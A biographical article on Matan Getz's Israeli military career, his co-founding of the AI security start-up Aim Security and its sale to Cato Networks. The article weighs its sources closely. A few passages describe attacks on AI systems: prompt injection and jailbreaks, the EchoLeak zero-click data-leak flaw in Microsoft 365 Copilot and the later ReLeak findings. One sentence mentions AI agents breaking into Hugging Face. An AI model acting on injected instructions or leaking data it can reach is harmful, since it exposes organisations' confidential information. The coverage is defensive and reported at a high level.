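# Matan Getz: career from Israeli military intelligence to Aim Security and Cato Networks

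## Military training and service, as his biographies describe them

Matan Getz is an Israeli technology executive who began his career in military intelligence. With Adir Gruss, another intelligence veteran, he founded Aim Security, which sold software for monitoring and restricting how businesses use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. Getz was chief executive until Cato Networks, a maker of secure cloud-based networks, bought the company in September 2025. He then took charge of Cato's AI security products.

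Nearly everything public about Getz's years in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) comes from him, Aim, or the venture capital firm that first backed Aim. The fullest account is *Matan Getz*, an undated paragraph on the security news site Dark Reading. According to it, he graduated from Talpiot, a training programme for gifted recruits, and built the military's largest defensive AI project as deputy chief information security officer (CISO) of the IDF. The paragraph also credits him with leading a division of 150 engineers as a chief information officer (CIO) in the intelligence unit 8200, and lists him as a recipient of the Israel Defense Prize.

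### Talpiot and Unit 8200

The IDF started Talpiot in 1979 on a proposal by Felix Dothan and Shaul Yatziv, two professors at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They proposed giving very able school leavers a scientific education and putting them to work on new military technology while they were still young. Candidates come from the nearly 10,000 top scorers on a test that all graduating high school students take. About 300 of them go on to two days of further tests, including group tasks in which the examiners change the instructions or cut the time halfway through. The first class had 25 cadets, and later ones had 50 to 60.

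Cadets study for a bachelor's degree in physics, mathematics or computer science at the Hebrew University, and train with the infantry, armoured corps, artillery and other branches between periods of study. The course lasts 40 months. Most graduates then move into research and development posts. The total commitment is nine years, compared with the three that Israeli law required of conscripts when the programme took its present form.

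Unit 8200 is the IDF's signals-intelligence and cyber unit, which gathers intelligence from intercepted communications and computer networks. Israel Hayom's *4 classified projects awarded Israel Defense Prize* (2021) described it as the "top apparatus" of the Military Intelligence Directorate. Many of its veterans have founded security companies. Talpiot is a way into a military career that can lead to Unit 8200, so Getz's claims to both are compatible. Press reports tend to omit Talpiot. For example, The Times of Israel's *Israeli cyber unicorn Cato snaps up Tel Aviv AI security startup* introduced Getz and Gruss only as graduates of Unit 8200 who had worked there on AI and cybersecurity projects.

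The Talpiot connection may also have mattered later. In an interview with FinSMEs, a site that covers company funding, Getz named Assaf Rappaport among Aim's first investors. Rappaport, who co-founded the cloud security company Wiz, is also a Talpiot graduate.

None of Getz's biographies gives a degree, a subject or a university. His profile at the start-up accelerator ICON describes his education only as "Talpiot graduate" (ICON's *Aim*). The normal Talpiot course ends in a science degree from the Hebrew University, but it isn't safe to assume that Getz has one. Omer Doron, another Talpiot alumnus who served in Unit 8200, completed his bachelor's degree while still at high school and took a master's later, according to his ICON profile (ICON's *Oz Security*).

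### Two senior posts and one AI project

Getz told FinSMEs that he had been deputy CISO of the IDF, and his biographies at Dark Reading and ICON list the same post. A CISO is responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data, so a deputy CISO of the IDF would help to protect the computers of the entire military. BIS Research's *Aim Security Secures $10M Seed Funding to Fortify GenAI Against Cyber Threats* (2024) instead describes him as former deputy CISO "at IDF Unit 8200", which would be a much smaller job covering one unit.

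The BIS Research version is probably a mistake. Getz's own account lists two posts, one in security for the whole IDF and one in computing for Unit 8200, and a hurried writer could easily merge them. Two other sources also suggest that the CISO's office is outside Unit 8200. The Org's *Raz Ashkenazi*, a profile of a man who ran the bureau of the IDF's CISO, places that office in the Joint Cyber Defense Division. CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, described the founders of a different company as "Ex-Unit 8200 and IDF CISO", as though these were separate backgrounds. A career profile and a brief newspaper description are weak evidence, but both agree with Getz's account.

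The description of the AI project has changed over time. In his first FinSMEs interview, which accompanied Aim's seed funding at the start of 2024, Getz said, "I built the military's largest data science defensive AI project." In a second interview a few months later, when Aim raised its next round, he called the project "one of the largest" and said he and Gruss had developed it together for Unit 8200 (FinSMEs, 2024). SecurityWeek called it "a major" project when reporting on that second round, and again when Cato bought Aim in 2025.

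| Source | Size of the project | Who built it | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Reading, undated | "the military's largest" | Getz, as deputy CISO | the IDF |
| ICON, undated | "the largest" | Getz, as deputy CISO | the IDF, by implication |
| FinSMEs, seed round | "the military's largest" | Getz | the IDF |
| FinSMEs, second round | "one of the largest" | Getz and Gruss | Unit 8200 |
| SecurityWeek, second round | "a major" project | Getz and Gruss | Unit 8200 |
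| SecurityWeek, sale to Cato | "a major" project | Getz and Gruss | Unit 8200 |

The biographies more likely describe one project with an edited description than two projects, one that Getz built for the IDF as deputy CISO and another that he and Gruss built inside Unit 8200. Every version contains the clumsy phrase "data science defensive AI project", with only the plural varying. If there was only one project, the later wording is safer to rely on because "one of the largest" is a weaker claim. The later version may still be wrong about who deserves the credit, since by then Aim was presenting two founders to customers and investors and had an obvious interest in a military success that belonged to both.

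Nobody outside the IDF can rank its software projects by size. The biographies don't describe what the project did. Its name suggests a system that searches large amounts of data for signs of an attack, but this is only a guess.

Getz's second post, as CIO, is better described. A CIO is responsible for an organisation's computing systems. In *Introducing Aim* (2024), an article on the company's website, Getz wrote that his goal at Unit 8200 was "to make data accessible to all employees and stakeholders". In an interview with FinSMEs he put more weight on safety, and spoke of driving "the secure and safe adoption of AI and big data". A CIO with Getz's goal tries to get data to as many people as can use it, while a security officer tries to keep it from people who should not have it. He told the interviewer that the work seemed to foreshadow his future career, in which Aim's pitch to companies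 was that their staff could use AI freely without leaking what they knew.

The figure of 150 engineers is the most consistent detail in the record, appearing in the Dark Reading biography, the first FinSMEs interview, the ICON profile and a recollection by YL Ventures, the firm that led Aim's seed round. Only the name of the group varies: it is a research and development "division" in the first two, a "cyber R&D division" at ICON and a "section" for YL Ventures. These may just be different translations from Hebrew. Getz's title is also slightly ambiguous. He is "a CIO at Unit 8200" in the FinSMEs interview but "the former CIO" in his own article, and only the first wording allows for several CIOs in the unit.

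According to Doron's profile at ICON, he commanded 50 engineers as a department lead in the same unit. Leading a group three times that size would make Getz a fairly senior manager, which fits the title. The four accounts agree, but all of them probably go back to Getz, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The Israel Defense Prize

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, established the prize to recognise what research and development staff contribute to the country's security, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Prize 2026 Awarded to IDF, Mossad, ISA & Defense Industries* (2026). It is named after Eliyahu Golomb, the unofficial commander of the Haganah, the main Jewish militia before the state existed. Past winners include the Uzi submachine gun, the Merkava tank and the Iron Dome air defence system. A committee recommends the winners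 and the defence minister approves them, as in 2022, according to Technion's *Prof. Eli Biham is a Member of the Israel Security Award Committee* (2022). Israel's president, the defence minister and the military's chief of staff then present the prize at a ceremony.

Of Getz's five claims, the Israel Defense Prize has the fewest sources. It appears in the Dark Reading biography, where his service "merited him the prestigious Israel Defense Prize". He didn't mention it in either FinSMEs interview, and it isn't in his ICON profile or *Introducing Aim*. These omissions are a little surprising, since he was a founder listing his credentials to the press.

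The Dark Reading sentence also reads as though he won the prize personally, but in recent years the announcements have named projects and organisations. In 2026 the Israel Ministry of Defense listed five winning projects, with recipients such as the Air Force, the Mossad, Unit 8200 and the arms maker Rafael. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *2023 Israel Defense Prizes Announced* (2023) likewise listed four projects and no individual winners. In earlier decades the winners included individuals. The list of laureates in *Israel Defense Prize*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, has Sasson Yitzhayek winning in 1972 for codebreaking in Unit 8200.

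So the claim most likely means that Getz belonged to a team whose project won. Unit 8200 had a part in winning projects in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and two of the prizes in those years went to cyber defence, the deputy CISO's field. In 2021 a joint project of the IDF's computer service directorate, the security agencies and other bodies won for a nationwide system against cyber attacks. In 2023 a cyber defence system built by all the branches of the IDF won. No public source connects Getz with either project.

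Secrecy would make any connection hard to find. iHLS's *Collaborations* reported an interview with one of the officers behind the 2021 cyber defence project, a branch head who called it a "Cyber Iron Dome", but identified him only as "Lt. Col. Y". An officer in Getz's position would very likely not have been named while he was serving, so his absence from the announcements is very weak evidence against a connection.

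### Dates, gaps and outside confirmation

The biographies contain no rank and no dates of enlistment or discharge. The best indication of how long Getz served comes from YL Ventures, whose writer recalled that he had spent "a decade in the IDF" leading a research and development section of Unit 8200. This makes sense as a loose description of ten years' service that ended with that role, and it is consistent with Talpiot's nine-year commitment. Read literally, it would leave no time for Talpiot or the deputy CISO post.

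In *Aim Security is joining Cato Networks!* (2025), Getz recalled that Aim's first software engineers arrived in November 2022. He was already building a company by then, which gives a rough end point for his service. Counting back ten years would put his enlistment in 2012 or somewhat earlier. This estimate relies on two recollections, and an unrecorded gap between the army and Aim would shift it.

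None of the accounts lists a civilian employer for Getz before Aim, and there is some reason to think he had none. In one answer in his first FinSMEs interview, he described both founders' backgrounds. He mentioned Gruss's civilian job as field chief technology officer at the data security company Laminar, but no job of his own between Unit 8200 and Aim.

The only dated episode in his military record is reserve duty after he co-founded Aim. Ofer Schreiber of YL Ventures wrote in *Ushering in the Next Revolution* (2024) that almost the entire company, including both founders, reported for duty when war broke out between Israel and Hamas in October 2023. Aim had not yet launched publicly, and they kept working on it while they served. Schreiber did not name their units.

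CTech's *Aim Security raises $10 million to secure GenAI enterprise adoption* and Help Net Security's *Aim Security raises $10 million to unlock the full potential of GenAI* both introduced the founders as veterans who "pioneered the use and adoption of AI and big data tools" in Unit 8200. The surrounding sentences are also almost identical, so the two reporters did not write them independently. The obvious common source is Aim's own announcement, and the number of press reports therefore does little to confirm the description.

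Schreiber's testimony is stronger evidence because an investor has good reason to check a founder's past before investing, although his firm had a stake in Aim and wanted it to succeed. He also wrote that most of Aim's employees came from technical backgrounds in elite intelligence units, and that the specialists the founders hired knew them by reputation in that community. Talpiot takes only a few dozen people a year, and Unit 8200 alumni are common in the Israeli security industry. Someone who falsely claimed to have served in either would soon meet people who knew the claim was false, and Getz was hiring such people. This supports the broad outline of his service much more than it supports the size of the AI project or the prize, which former colleagues might not know about or be free to discuss. No known statement from the IDF or a former commander names him and confirms his posts.

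## Founding and leading Aim Security

Getz's co-founder, Adir Gruss, was already known in the start-up world. His IDF posts included security researcher, team leader, product manager and director of a research and development department, according to The Org's *Adir G*. Getz told FinSMEs that Gruss had also commanded the IDF's "most elite cybersecurity course". Gruss then became field chief technology officer (CTO) at Laminar, a Tel Aviv start-up whose software showed companies what data they held in public clouds, as SecurityWeek's *Cloud Data Security Startup Laminar Raises $30 Million* explained. The job covered product strategy, sales and technical work, so he had seen how a young security company finds customers.

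At Aim, Getz was chief executive and Gruss was CTO. Neither has described in detail how they divided the work, but their public appearances suggest that they divided it according to their titles. Getz spoke for the company when it raised money or announced customers, and Gruss spoke for it on security research. Getz had managed engineers in the army, but Aim's vice president for research and development, Eli Lutsky, presumably ran the engineering team from day to day.

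### The reason Getz gave

Getz has explained the company in much the same way since its launch. Businesses wanted generative AI because it made their staff more productive, but their security teams had no good way to control it. They could block the tools and lose the benefit, or allow them and risk leaking confidential data. In his article introducing Aim, Getz seemed more troubled by the blocking than by the leaks, writing that it was "unbearable to us" to think that fear or misunderstanding would hold the technology back. This is an unusual complaint from a former security officer, though it fits his other army job, which was giving more people access to data.

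He also argued for starting a new company rather than leaving established security firms to add a feature to their existing products. Many businesses use data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential information leaving the organisation. Getz told FinSMEs that such products could not "see and analyze at a prompt level", meaning they could not make sense of what an employee typed into a chatbot.

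The choice between banning generative AI and allowing its unrestricted use was probably less stark than he made it sound. Aim's launch announcement, which Help Net Security carried, cited a 2023 McKinsey survey. By Aim's summary, 53% of respondents considered cybersecurity the most acute risk of generative AI, and only 38% of those whose organisations had adopted it said they could mitigate its risks. These figures are evidence that companies were worried, but not that they had only those two options. Aim's early customers described something in between. Drew Robertson, CISO at the lender Finance of America, said that regulation and concern for customers' data made adoption "challenging".

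### When the company began

Sources put Aim's founding in 2022, 2023 or 2024. They appear to be counting from different events.

The earliest of these is incorporation. Startupim's *Aim Security*, an entry in a database of Israeli start-ups, reproduces Israeli Companies Registrar data that give the date as 1 June 2022. Most other sources also give 2022, including Cato Networks (2025) in its announcement of the purchase and Canaan's *Aim Security*, a listing by the firm that led Aim's second funding round. Both companies had good reason to check Aim's legal papers before paying for shares. Jewish Business News' *Founded by IDF cyber Unit 8200 Grad, Aim Security Offers a GenAI* gave the same year when Aim launched.

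Aim then hired its first software engineers, who Getz recalls started in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company worked without publicity until it launched on 31 January 2024. Startupim gives January 2024 as the founding date, probably because Aim launched that month, but the registrar's data on the same page contradict this.

The year 2023 is harder to explain because it comes from Getz himself. He told FinSMEs in 2024 that he co-founded Aim in 2023, and SecurityWeek's *Aim Security Raises $18M to Secure Customers’ Implementation of AI Apps* gave the same year. In his earlier interview, he said Aim won numerous customers "in under one year since its founding", which would put the founding no earlier than the start of 2023. CTech's *Cyber unicorn Cato acquires Aim Security for $350 million* described Aim in September 2025 as two and a half years old, which suggests about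 the same date.

Aim Security hired engineers before 2023, so that year is wrong as a founding date in the ordinary sense. The founders may have received their first large investment or settled on generative AI as their market in early 2023, and Getz could reasonably think of either as the real start. A later date also made the company's growth look faster, which could help in an interview about fundraising.

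The second possibility deserves some weight. Aim was founded in June 2022, almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so companies' debates about whether to block ChatGPT can't have been the original reason for the business. Getz has given two slightly different accounts of the idea. In the article introducing Aim, he wrote that he and Gruss had seen AI emerging "years ago" and knew that securing it would matter. In his 2025 post about the sale, he said that customers' reactions after ChatGPT came out convinced them of a fundamental shift. Schreiber, whose firm YL Ventures was their first backer, remembered founders who adapted quickly to feedback and took up new ideas from their calls with CISOs. They most likely began with a looser plan, perhaps already involving AI, and narrowed it once they saw how businesses responded to ChatGPT.

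The company's earlier name doesn't settle the matter. Startupim and the World Economic Forum's *Aim Security*, a short company profile, both state that Aim was "formerly known as Haka Security". The identical wording suggests that one copied the other or both used the same database. The name is probably genuine, since nobody had an obvious reason to invent it, but neither source dates the change, and Getz did not use the old name in his articles or interviews. The registrar's entry for the company's purpose doesn't help either, because it permits any lawful business.

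If Getz was involved from the date of incorporation, he had probably left full-time army service by the middle of 2022, a few months earlier than the first hires alone would suggest.

### Two rounds of funding

Aim raised $28 million in two rounds. The first was a $10 million seed round, in which a start-up sells shares to build its product and find its first customers. Aim announced this funding on the day it launched. YL Ventures, a venture capital firm that specialises in young cybersecurity companies, led the round, which normally means it negotiated the terms and invested the most.

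Getz told FinSMEs that the other seed investors included the investment group Cyber Club London, Operator Partners, Wiz's chief executive Assaf Rappaport, and Shmil Levy, whom he described as the founding partner of Sequoia Israel. He also listed angel investors from Google and the security companies Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks. Getz named only Rappaport from Wiz, but Aim's announcement credited "the founders of Wiz."

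The seed round's closing date is not public, but Aim probably received the money well before announcing it. The company had employed engineers for more than a year by then, and Getz implies in his article that it had the seed funding from the outset. Start-ups in stealth often wait to announce funding until they also have a product to advertise.

Aim announced its second round, an $18 million Series A, on 17 June 2024. Investors at this stage pay for a company to expand after it has shown that customers will buy. Canaan Partners, an American venture capital firm that then managed more than $7 billion, led the round, and YL Ventures invested again. In its announcement, Aim called this "among the fastest Series A rounds in cybersecurity history" but gave no ranking. The announcement came four and a half months after the seed announcement. If the seed money did come earlier than announced, the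 gap between the investments was longer and the claim is less impressive.

In *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security*, Lennon wrote on SecurityWeek that Aim raised the $18 million in June 2025, but the year is almost certainly a mistake. SecurityWeek's earlier report on the round placed it four months after the launch. The dated list of stories in CTech's *Aim Security* includes a report on the round from 17 June 2024, and SiliconANGLE (2025) also gave June 2024 when it covered the sale.

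Getz planned to spend the new money on developing the product and selling it worldwide. He also planned a bigger sales push in the United States in the medium term. He and Gruss also joined Batch 14 of SV101, a programme for start-up founders run by the accelerator ICON. ICON's profiles of them are undated, so it's unclear whether they took part before or after the Series A.

### What Aim sold

Aim's customers were security teams at large organisations. Its product had to deal with employees using other companies' AI tools, businesses building their own AI applications, and AI agents acting inside a company's systems.

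To monitor employees' use of AI, Aim's software first identified which tools they were using, including any that the security team had never approved, which the industry calls "shadow AI". SecurityWeek's *Aim Security Raises $10M to Tackle Shadow AI* explained that these tools created extra work for security teams, who had to trace each one, assess its risks and find out whether its maker trained models on what users submitted. Aim then monitored what employees typed. The software could alert the security team if, for example, someone pasted a list of customers into a public chatbot, and the company could set rules about what to allow.

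Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot created a different problem because they read a company's own emails and documents. Getz warned that these tools could "flatten the authorization layer", meaning an employee might receive an answer drawn from a file they had no permission to open. Aim's software looked for this kind of unauthorised access. At the time of the seed round, Getz named the assistants as one of the company's most pressing use cases.

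When a company builds its own AI application, such as a chatbot for customers, outsiders may attack it with a jailbreak, a request worded to get round the model's restrictions, or a prompt injection, which inserts text that the model wrongly treats as instructions. Aim's "AI Firewall" sat between the application and its users, checking traffic for attacks and applying the company's rules. It worked with applications in the company's own data centre or in the cloud.

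Agents increase the risk because they can take actions as well as answer questions. Cato Networks described the firewall as covering exchanges among users, agents, internal applications and models. Aim also scanned agents and models during development for unsafe settings and vulnerabilities to fix before release. It monitored employees' own agents too, including coding tools such as Cursor.

Agents became a larger part of the pitch over time. In the January 2024 announcement, they appeared briefly as something companies were starting to add to their applications. By September 2025, they featured in all three uses Cato listed. These descriptions come from Aim and then from its buyer, Cato, and neither company published figures for how many leaks or attacks the software stopped.

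### Customers and growth

Aim had paying or trial customers before its launch, according to Schreiber, and several of their security chiefs publicly endorsed it. Sarah Hendrickson, CISO at the health technology company Cerebral, credited Aim with helping to verify that sensitive data wasn't leaking to public AI tools and with providing a secure alternative. Israel Bryski, CISO at MIO Partners, valued being able to see how employees used generative AI, and wrote that Aim had helped the firm's generative AI committee shape its strategy. Robertson's endorsement from Finance of America appeared at the launch and again, almost word for word, with the Series A. Aim chose to publish these testimonials, but endorsements from named executives at regulated companies are still decent evidence that the product was in use.

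In his second interview with FinSMEs, Getz cited Finance of America and MIO as adopters. He also said Aim had "partnered" with Mitsubishi, but didn't say which Mitsubishi company he meant or whether it was paying for the software. In 2025 he added "one of the world's largest financial services companies", which he didn't name, and wrote of helping CISOs at Fortune 500 companies.

His claims about growth are the company's own and fairly vague. He said in 2024 that the platform let "thousands of employees" use hundreds of AI applications. That isn't many for a company selling to large organisations, since one big customer could account for all of them. He also said that revenue had risen significantly in the preceding months, but gave no figure. He spoke of "hundreds of customers, prospects and partners", which would be true even if nearly all of them were prospects.

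Investors and reporters took the company seriously. In July 2024 CTech listed it among five leading Israeli generative AI start-ups that had raised money that year. Prompt Security, also on the list, worked in the same field, and Schreiber acknowledged that many other teams were attempting the same thing. Getz's later claim that Aim "pioneered the term AI Security" is doubtful. SecurityWeek's report on Aim's seed round linked to an earlier story about another Israeli start-up, and that story's headline used the phrase.

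Aim stayed small under Getz. CTech put its staff at around 30 when Cato bought it, while Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* (2025) gave 40. Both figures are far below the 150 engineers he said he had led in Unit 8200. At Aim, he also had to raise money and find customers. A writer at YL Ventures, an investor in Aim, praised his warmth as a leader and the "clarity and decisiveness" he brought from the army. No former employee's account is available for comparison.

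### EchoLeak

Aim became much better known in June 2025, when its research team disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. The flaw could have let an outsider obtain confidential information that Copilot could access. It was a "zero-click" vulnerability, meaning an attack could work without the victim opening or clicking on anything.

The researchers found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, is based mostly on an interview with Gruss. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found more problems in May, and Aim waited until Microsoft had dealt with them before publishing on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was a very long time for such a fix, and said it took that long partly because the problem was so new. Microsoft thanked Aim and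 said that no customers had been affected. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* also reported no known case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

Goldman called Aim's discovery the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described it as an extended variant of attacks that people had already found in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, since the underlying weakness was familiar but Aim had shown that it could affect one of the most widely used AI assistants without any mistake by the user.

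This was excellent publicity for a company of a few dozen people. Since its launch, Aim had been telling businesses that assistants connected to their internal data were risky, and Microsoft had now publicly thanked it for finding an example. Gruss told Fortune that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified" of using agents regularly. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Aim was already offering temporary protections to clients whose other agents might have similar flaws.

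*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported in December 2026 that, after Microsoft's repair, Cato's AI researchers had found three more zero-click ways to take data from the same product.

The research team deserves the credit for EchoLeak and, judging by public accounts, Gruss deserves more of it than Getz. Gruss explained the work to Fortune and described himself as one of the researchers, while no account describes Getz as taking part in the technical discovery. Getz's contribution was to build and fund a company that could spend about three months analyzing another firm's product. Cato cited EchoLeak when it announced its purchase of Aim, less than three months after the flaw became public.

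## The sale to Cato Networks and his role there

Cato bought Aim a little over three years after Aim was incorporated and 19 months after it launched publicly. With the sale, Getz went from running a company of a few dozen people to running one product line in a company of about 1,400.

### What Cato sells

Shlomo Kramer and Gur Shatz founded Cato in 2015. It sells secure access service edge (SASE), which combines a company's network and security in one cloud service. Globes' *Cato Networks completes $100m secondary offering* (2026) contrasted this with the older arrangement, in which a company buys networking and security products from several makers and maintains them itself. Under that arrangement, a business with offices in ten countries might have a router and a firewall in each, plus another system for staff working from home.

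A Cato customer instead connects its offices, laptops, data centres and cloud applications to Cato's worldwide network. Traffic enters at one of more than 85 sites, called points of presence, where Cato's software inspects it, applies the customer's security rules and sends it on to its destination.

Kramer, Cato's chief executive, co-founded Check Point, which sold the first commercial firewall, in 1993 and the web security company Imperva in 2002, according to his Cato biography. He was also an early investor in Palo Alto Networks. By September 2025 investors valued Cato at $4.8 billion, and its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had passed $300 million, though the company was not yet profitable.

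Cato was well placed to see how its customers used AI, since an employee's messages to ChatGPT or an agent's requests to other software could pass through its network. It was less able to judge what those messages and requests contained, a gap Getz had also pointed out in data loss prevention software. Aim had a product that addressed this gap, and a research team that had just become known for EchoLeak.

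Other security companies were making similar purchases. In 2025 SentinelOne bought Prompt Security for about $250 million and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for about $650 million. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the technology research firm Forrester, listed these among eight such deals in 18 months. Forrester thought the buyers wanted skilled staff and a faster route to market, but above all did not want to be the only major vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. Cato may also have wanted to grow faster by selling a new product to its thousands of existing customers. It hoped to list on Nasdaq, and CTech noted that investors would expect rapid growth.

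### From talks to announcement

On 28 August 2025, Calcalist's *Cyber unicorn Cato Networks in advanced talks to acquire Aim Security* put the likely price at $350–400 million. Both companies declined to comment. Cato announced the acquisition, its first, on 3 September, along with an additional $50 million in funding from the investment firm Acrew Capital.

Akamai and Check Point also tried to buy Aim, but Cato offered more, according to unnamed sources cited by CTech. Neither Akamai nor Check Point has confirmed this, but Check Point, which Kramer helped to found, later bought Lakera, another AI security start-up, so it was interested in buying such a company.

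The sale's legal closing date isn't public. Cato Networks announced that it had "acquired" Aim, while Scheer reported for Reuters the same day that Cato "was buying" the company. Getz therefore moved to Cato on 3 September 2025 or soon afterwards.

### The price

Cato did not disclose what it paid, as CyberScoop's *Cato Networks acquires AI security startup Aim Security* confirmed. The press published several estimates.

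| Source | Estimate | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calcalist, before the announcement | $350–400 million | none |
| CTech, after the announcement | $300–350 million, in cash and shares | none |
| Scheer (Reuters) | around $350 million | sources close to the deal |
| The Times of Israel | around $350 million | none |
| Globes | $375 million | PitchBook |

The best estimate of the sale price is about $350 million. Reuters attributed that figure to people close to the deal, and it falls within both of the ranges that Calcalist and its English-language site published. The estimate from PitchBook, which collects data on private investments, looks more precise, but it is exactly the midpoint of Calcalist's first range, so PitchBook may have derived it from that report.

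Cato paid $350 million for Aim, 12.5 times what investors had put into it. That was almost $12 million per employee by CTech's count of around 30, or a little under $9 million by Globes' count of 40. Neither outlet explained its count, and the two may have used figures from different months. Aim never published its revenue, but sales alone are unlikely to have justified the price for a company of either size. Cato was probably paying mostly for the technology, the people and the time it would save.

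Cato's latest funding round reached $409 million, but Calcalist reported that roughly $120 million of it went to employees who were selling their own shares, which left Cato with less than $290 million. CTech later overlooked this when it suggested that the round was enough to cover the purchase. Paying partly in shares would have reduced the cash Cato needed.

CTech named Getz and Gruss among the biggest beneficiaries of the sale. Any figure for what Getz received would be a guess, because neither the size of his stake in Aim nor Cato's split of the payment between cash and shares is public. If he took part of his payment in Cato shares, he had a financial reason to make the combined business succeed.

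### Why Getz sold

Getz gave his reasons for selling in a post on the day of the announcement. He wrote that many companies had asked about buying Aim, but he did not feel that "it was time to bring the ship to shore" until he met Kramer. He found that Cato shared Aim's values and could help it pursue its mission faster. He compared Cato to a cross between an aircraft carrier and a racing boat, presumably meaning that it was large but could move quickly.

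Getz's post doesn't mention money, which is unsurprising because he was writing to customers, investors and staff. He could have liked Kramer and also preferred the highest bid. His account fits CTech's report that Aim had several potential buyers.

Getz could have kept Aim independent. Noma, an Israeli competitor, had raised $100 million about a month earlier and planned to stay independent. But competing had become harder for Aim. Established security companies were buying start-ups to fill the gap he had identified, and would soon be selling the resulting products to their existing customers. A start-up with 30 or 40 employees would have struggled to match their sales teams. Forrester saw similar pressures on young AI security companies, including tight security budgets and the cost of meeting different countries' rules. Getz cited none of these pressures, so they are at most part of the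 reason he sold.

Getz also told customers that he would report directly to Kramer and "lead the AI security offering at Cato". He promised that the whole Aim team, including the engineers, researchers and sales staff, would come with him and keep supporting customers, and that Aim's development plans would continue at a faster pace.

Perhaps the most important promise to existing customers was that Aim would support them whatever other technology they used. These customers might have had no connection with Cato, and they could reasonably have worried that the new owner would make them move their networks to its platform to keep Aim's software.

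### Vice president of AI security

In an announcement on 17 March 2026, Cato Networks (2026) quoted Getz and gave his title as "vice president of AI security". The announcement introduced Cato AI Security, which brought Aim's technology into Cato's platform. SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks rolls out Neural Edge and AI Security* (2026) gave him the same title that day, but it was reporting the announcement and used the same quotation, so it adds little confirmation.

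Cato AI Security covers employees' use of AI tools, customers' own AI applications, and AI agents, much as Aim's product did. Cato Networks says the software first connects to a customer's systems to find out which agents are running there. It then logs the agents' prompts, actions and use of other tools, and applies controls while they work. Without such a log, a company may be unable to tell what an agent did or why.

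The main change was that customers already using Cato's network could now write rules for AI in the same place as their other security rules, and the AI product could use the rest of the platform's data about a user or device. Marc Crudgington, who is responsible for cybersecurity at Crane Worldwide Logistics, said the advantage for his company was that AI security wasn't "another console or separate enforcement layer". Cato published his endorsement, but the benefit he described is practical, because security teams often have to switch between many separate products.

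Companies could also buy Cato AI Security without the rest of the platform. This was consistent with Getz's promise to support customers whatever technology they used, although no former Aim customer has said publicly how the change went. When Cato bought Aim, it promised to offer the technology within its platform in early 2026, and it met that timetable by launching six and a half months later.

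Cato launched a second product, Neural Edge, on the same day. It consists of Nvidia graphics processors installed at Cato's points of presence. Interpreting a prompt takes an AI model and a lot of computing power, and Cato argued that sending this work to an outside cloud gave less predictable results. With its own processors, it could analyse traffic where it already inspected it. Getz spoke for both products in the announcement, saying that AI was changing "the threats we face and the defenses we need". No source credits him with designing either one. Neural Edge looks more like the work of Cato's network engineers, since it also speeds up the detection of ordinary threats.

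### His position since March 2026

The latest known confirmation of Getz's title is still from 17 March 2026. Ten days later, Nimmy Reichenberg, Cato's senior vice president of product marketing, spoke for the company about the two new products in SiliconANGLE's *AI is breaking the old security model, forcing SASE to evolve* (2026). Marketing executives normally present new products, so this is not evidence about Getz's standing.

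In August 2026, Cato's leadership page listed Kramer, the company's other chief officers and the head of its sales partnerships, but not Getz. This is poor evidence that Getz had left, because the page also omitted Reichenberg, who held a more senior title in March. The page seems to list only people above the rank of vice president.

It is unclear whom Getz reports to now. The only source for his reporting directly to Kramer is his own post from September 2025, which described what would happen after the sale. According to Cato's leadership page, Ofir Agasi directs product management and Eyal Heiman directs research and engineering. Getz's work must have overlapped with theirs once Aim's software became part of the main platform. He may still report to Kramer, since a chief executive can easily make an exception for the founder of a company he has just bought, but no later source confirms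 this.

Kramer was still chief executive on 7 August 2026, when Fortune published his commentary on AI security after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kramer (2026), in *The godfather of Israeli cybersecurity*).

The business Getz took charge of has grown, at least by Cato's account. In July 2026, Cato reported high demand for Cato AI Security, according to Globes' *Cato Networks annual recurring revenue exceeds $415m* (2026). Cato's total annual recurring revenue had risen from $350 million in February to more than $415 million. Cato didn't say how much of the increase came from AI security, and the company was already growing at a similar rate before it bought Aim.

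In October 2026 Cato also introduced Cato AI Endpoint, a small program for employees' computers. Sencicle (2026), in *Cato Networks launches endpoint client*, explained that it was meant to cover AI use that browser-only tools would miss, such as desktop applications and agents running on an employee's machine. On 17 November Cato Networks (2026) announced AgentSense, which it described as a patented way to stop an agent's harmful actions before they take effect. By early December, when Simonovich published the ReLeak research, Cato's website also listed an AI red teaming service, which tests AI systems by attacking them.

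These products all belong to the area Getz was leading in March 2026. How much he contributed to any of them is not known.
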